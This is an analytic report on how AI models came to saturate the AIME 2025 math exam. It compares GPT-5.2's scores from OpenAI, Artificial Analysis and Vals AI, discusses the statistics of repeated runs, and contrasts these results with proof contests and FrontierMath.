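The words "on these 30 questions" matter, because extra runs only repeat the same exam. Imagine that 5% of all AIME-style questions are of a kind that a model always gets wrong. There is a 21% chance that a given exam includes none of them. The model would then score 100% on every run, and a thousand runs wouldn't reveal the weakness. For a claim about AIME questions in general, the limit therefore stays near 9.5% however often the tester repeats the exam. (This treats the exam as a random sample of questions,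 which is only roughly true, since its writers aim for a similar spread of difficulty each year.)

Repeating the exam doesn't raise the maximum score. It can distinguish between models just below that score, but only with many runs. A tester would need about 2,300 answers from each model, or 77 runs of the exam per model, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 98% and 99% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level.

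### Independent scores for GPT-5.2

Two testing companies ran GPT-5.2 themselves, and neither got 100%. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists it at 99.0%. The company runs each question ten times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so that score is 297 right answers out of 300. Vals AI reported 96.88% over eight runs each of the 2024 and 2025 exams, or 465 right answers out of 480.

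| Tester | Exam | Reasoning effort | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AIME 2025 | xhigh | – | 100.0% |
| Artificial Analysis | AIME 2025 | xhigh | 3 of 300 | 99.0% |
| Vals AI | AIME 2024 and 2025 | xhigh | 15 of 480 | 96.88% |

Reasoning effort doesn't seem to explain the differences, since all three testers used xhigh, although Vals AI lists that setting for its GPT-5.2 tests in general rather than for AIME specifically.

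Chance could easily explain the gap between OpenAI's score and Artificial Analysis' score. If OpenAI's score came from 150 answers and the model was equally prone to error in both tests, all three mistakes would fall among Artificial Analysis' 300 answers about 30% of the time.

Chance is unlikely to explain Vals AI's lower score. If GPT-5.2 were 99% accurate on both exams, it would average about five mistakes in 480 answers, and it would make at least 15 in fewer than one in 5,000 such tests.

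GPT-5.2 most likely fell short of a perfect score in Vals AI's ranking because the ranking includes the 2024 exam. Vals AI says that a model's performance can vary significantly between the two years, and OpenAI's o3 with tools did worse on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one. Vals AI's ranking gives only the combined figure, so GPT-5.2's score on the 2025 exam could be anywhere from 93.75%, if all 15 mistakes were on that exam, to 100%, if they were all on the 2024 exam. This is compatible with the perfect score OpenAI reported but doesn't confirm it.

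Differences in marking may also contribute. Artificial Analysis repeats its answer-box instruction after the question and uses a language model to back up its marking program, so it is less likely than Vals AI to reject a correct answer because of its format.

Vals AI also reports lower scores than OpenAI for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, by 0.7 to 9 points. Since the gap is in the same direction for every model, it seems to come from a difference in the questions or the procedure rather than from chance in the GPT-5.2 result.

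Another clue is that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 96.67% and 96.88%. A model that missed the same two questions out of 60 on every run would score 96.67%. Perhaps all four models got the same two questions wrong, or their correct answers to those questions were marked wrong, but the averages alone aren't enough to tell.

Artificial Analysis provides the better check on OpenAI's claim because it used only AIME 2025. Its result suggests that GPT-5.2 was at or very near the maximum. Some coverage mixed up the two checks. The education company DeepLearning.AI gave GPT-5.2's AIME 2025 score as 99% in *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* and as 96.88% in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The 96.88% figure matches Vals AI's score for the two years combined.

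### How testers came to drop the exam

Balunović and colleagues predicted saturation before OpenAI reported either perfect score. In a 2025 paper, they wrote that the best models already solved nearly every question except the hardest in contests that mark only final answers, and they expected such contests to saturate "possibly as early as 2026". They had already left out the Kangaroo, an easier contest, for this reason.

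On 9 July 2025, xAI announced that Grok 4 Heavy, which had a reported score of 100% on AIME 2025, "saturates most academic benchmarks". xAI was promoting its own product, and in the same announcement it reported much lower scores on harder tests, including 50.7% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects.

On 5 August 2025, two days before OpenAI released GPT-5, Artificial Analysis added AIME 2025 to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into a single score for ranking models. In the same update, it removed two older mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500. In January 2026, less than a month after GPT-5.2's perfect score, it removed AIME 2025 too. The company later stopped reporting new AIME 2025 results.

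VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* described the January change as a way to restore room for improvement. The top models had scored 73 on the old index and 50 or below on the new one. One of the new tests, CritPt, consists of unpublished research-level physics problems, and GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 11.5%.

Vals AI kept running AIME for longer. Its last results are from 16 April 2026, and it now says it has stopped testing new models on the exam because performance "has saturated".

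The bunching of scores below 100% probably did more than GPT-5.2's 100% to make AIME 2025 seem saturated. Artificial Analysis removed two other tests along with it in January. One was MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The article also gives possible contamination as a reason to distrust high scores on such tests.

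In Vals AI's final ranking, the top 12 models came from six companies and scored between 95.42% and 98.13%. That is a spread of 13 answers out of 480, or less than one question per 30-question exam. The order within this group means little, since the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score alone is about ±1.6 points.

OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 got one fewer answer right than GPT-5.2. It used about a fifth fewer tokens per question, so it may well have been a better model, but the score couldn't show that. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model that costs less than a third as much per token as GPT-5.4, got only five fewer answers right than GPT-5.4.

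AIME 2025 still separated models further down the ranking. Of the 96 results Vals AI listed, only 27 were above 90%, and the lowest was 0.42%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.42% when it reasoned at length before answering and 76.88% when it didn't. Someone training a small model, or checking how much a reasoning setting helps, could still learn something from the exam. But it was saturated as a way to rank the best models, which was how the companies had mostly used it.

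### Were the hardest questions still unsolved?

One objection is that models can average in the mid-nineties and still be unable to solve some questions. If so, the exam would still have had something to measure when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

Epoch AI's analysis by difficulty is the best evidence on this. It groups AIME questions by their position on the paper, on a scale that continues into the USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

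| Difficulty | Questions | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME 1–13 | several models above 95% at each level |
| 6 | AIME 14–15 | GPT-5, 69% |
| 7 | easier USAMO and IMO problems | at least one success on every problem |
| 8 | medium USAMO and IMO problems | nearly all solved, mostly by unreleased models |
| 9 | hardest USAMO and IMO problems | none solved |

GPT-5 was weakest on Questions 14 and 15 of the two AIME exams, though it solved each of these four problems at least once in four attempts. Because four problems are a small sample, Epoch AI checked for the same pattern on the harder half of the HMMT. GPT-5 scored 78% on those 15 problems and solved all but one at least once. The smaller GPT-5 mini solved the remaining one. This supports Epoch AI's view that the main problem was reliability.

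The objection is therefore partly right about August 2025. But four questions are too few to rank the world's best models. Going from 69% to 100% on them adds only 4.2 points to the total, and the 69% is a rough estimate. With 11 right answers out of 16, GPT-5's true rate could have been anywhere from about 41% to 89%.

By December that small gap had nearly closed. Artificial Analysis recorded three wrong answers for GPT-5.2. If all three were on the four hardest questions, it would still have got 37 of its 40 attempts at them right, or 92.5%.

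### Proofs and research-level problems

Models can reach the top score on a test while still having plenty of room to improve in the subject it covers. Balunović and colleagues showed this in spring 2025, when they gave leading models the six proof problems of the 2025 USAMO. Two judges marked each solution out of seven points without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | AIME 2025 | USAMO 2025 (out of 42) | USAMO 2025 |
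|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 10.1 | 24% |
| o3 | 89.2% | 9.2 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 8.1 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 2.0 | 5% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 0.9 | 2% |

Despite its high AIME score, o3-mini averaged less than one point out of 42 on the USAMO, where the median human contestant scored 15 points, or 35.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned almost all its points on two of the six problems.

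Unlike the AIME, the USAMO requires proofs. Its problems are also harder, starting at level 7 on Epoch AI's scale, and the table can't separate the effects of these two differences. Balunović and colleagues add that comparison with human scores is tricky, because everyone who takes the USAMO has already done very well on the AIME.

The format itself may matter. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that contests with whole-number answers usually require quite different skills from proof contests or the work of mathematicians. A model that assumes a pattern will continue, without proving it, can still get full marks on the AIME but would lose points in a proof contest.

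The gap on proofs narrowed within months. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that no model did well on the USAMO in March, but that by May Google's Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved a "medium-hard" problem from it. In July, xAI reported 61.9% on the USAMO for Grok 4 Heavy, and several unreleased models solved five of the six problems at the IMO.

The results OpenAI reported at GPT-5.2's launch provide a second contrast. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100% on AIME 2025 without Python, but with Python it scored only 40.3% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 and 14.6% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

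FrontierMath also had room to show the improvement over GPT-5.1, which had scored 31.0% on Tiers 1 to 3. Tier 4 was less informative because it has only 48 problems. GPT-5.1 solved six of them (12.5%) and GPT-5.2 solved seven (14.6%), and a difference of one problem is too small to separate the two models.

FrontierMath scores then rose close to the maximum in less than a year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the best scores as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. It doesn't name the tiers, but 40% fits Tiers 1 to 3 and is far above GPT-5.2 Thinking's score on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for the model of that name and describes the tier as saturated.

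The two scores in Todd's comparison come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model can't reach 100% on a test with wrong answers in its key, so the errors had held the earlier scores down.

If 42% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were impossible to get right in their old form, and GPT-5.2 got credit for none of them, its score of 40.3% would mean it solved about 69% of the sound problems. This is an upper estimate, because some of the errors may have been minor, and it is still 25 points below 94%. Corrections may account for a good part of the rise, but better models must account for much of it too.
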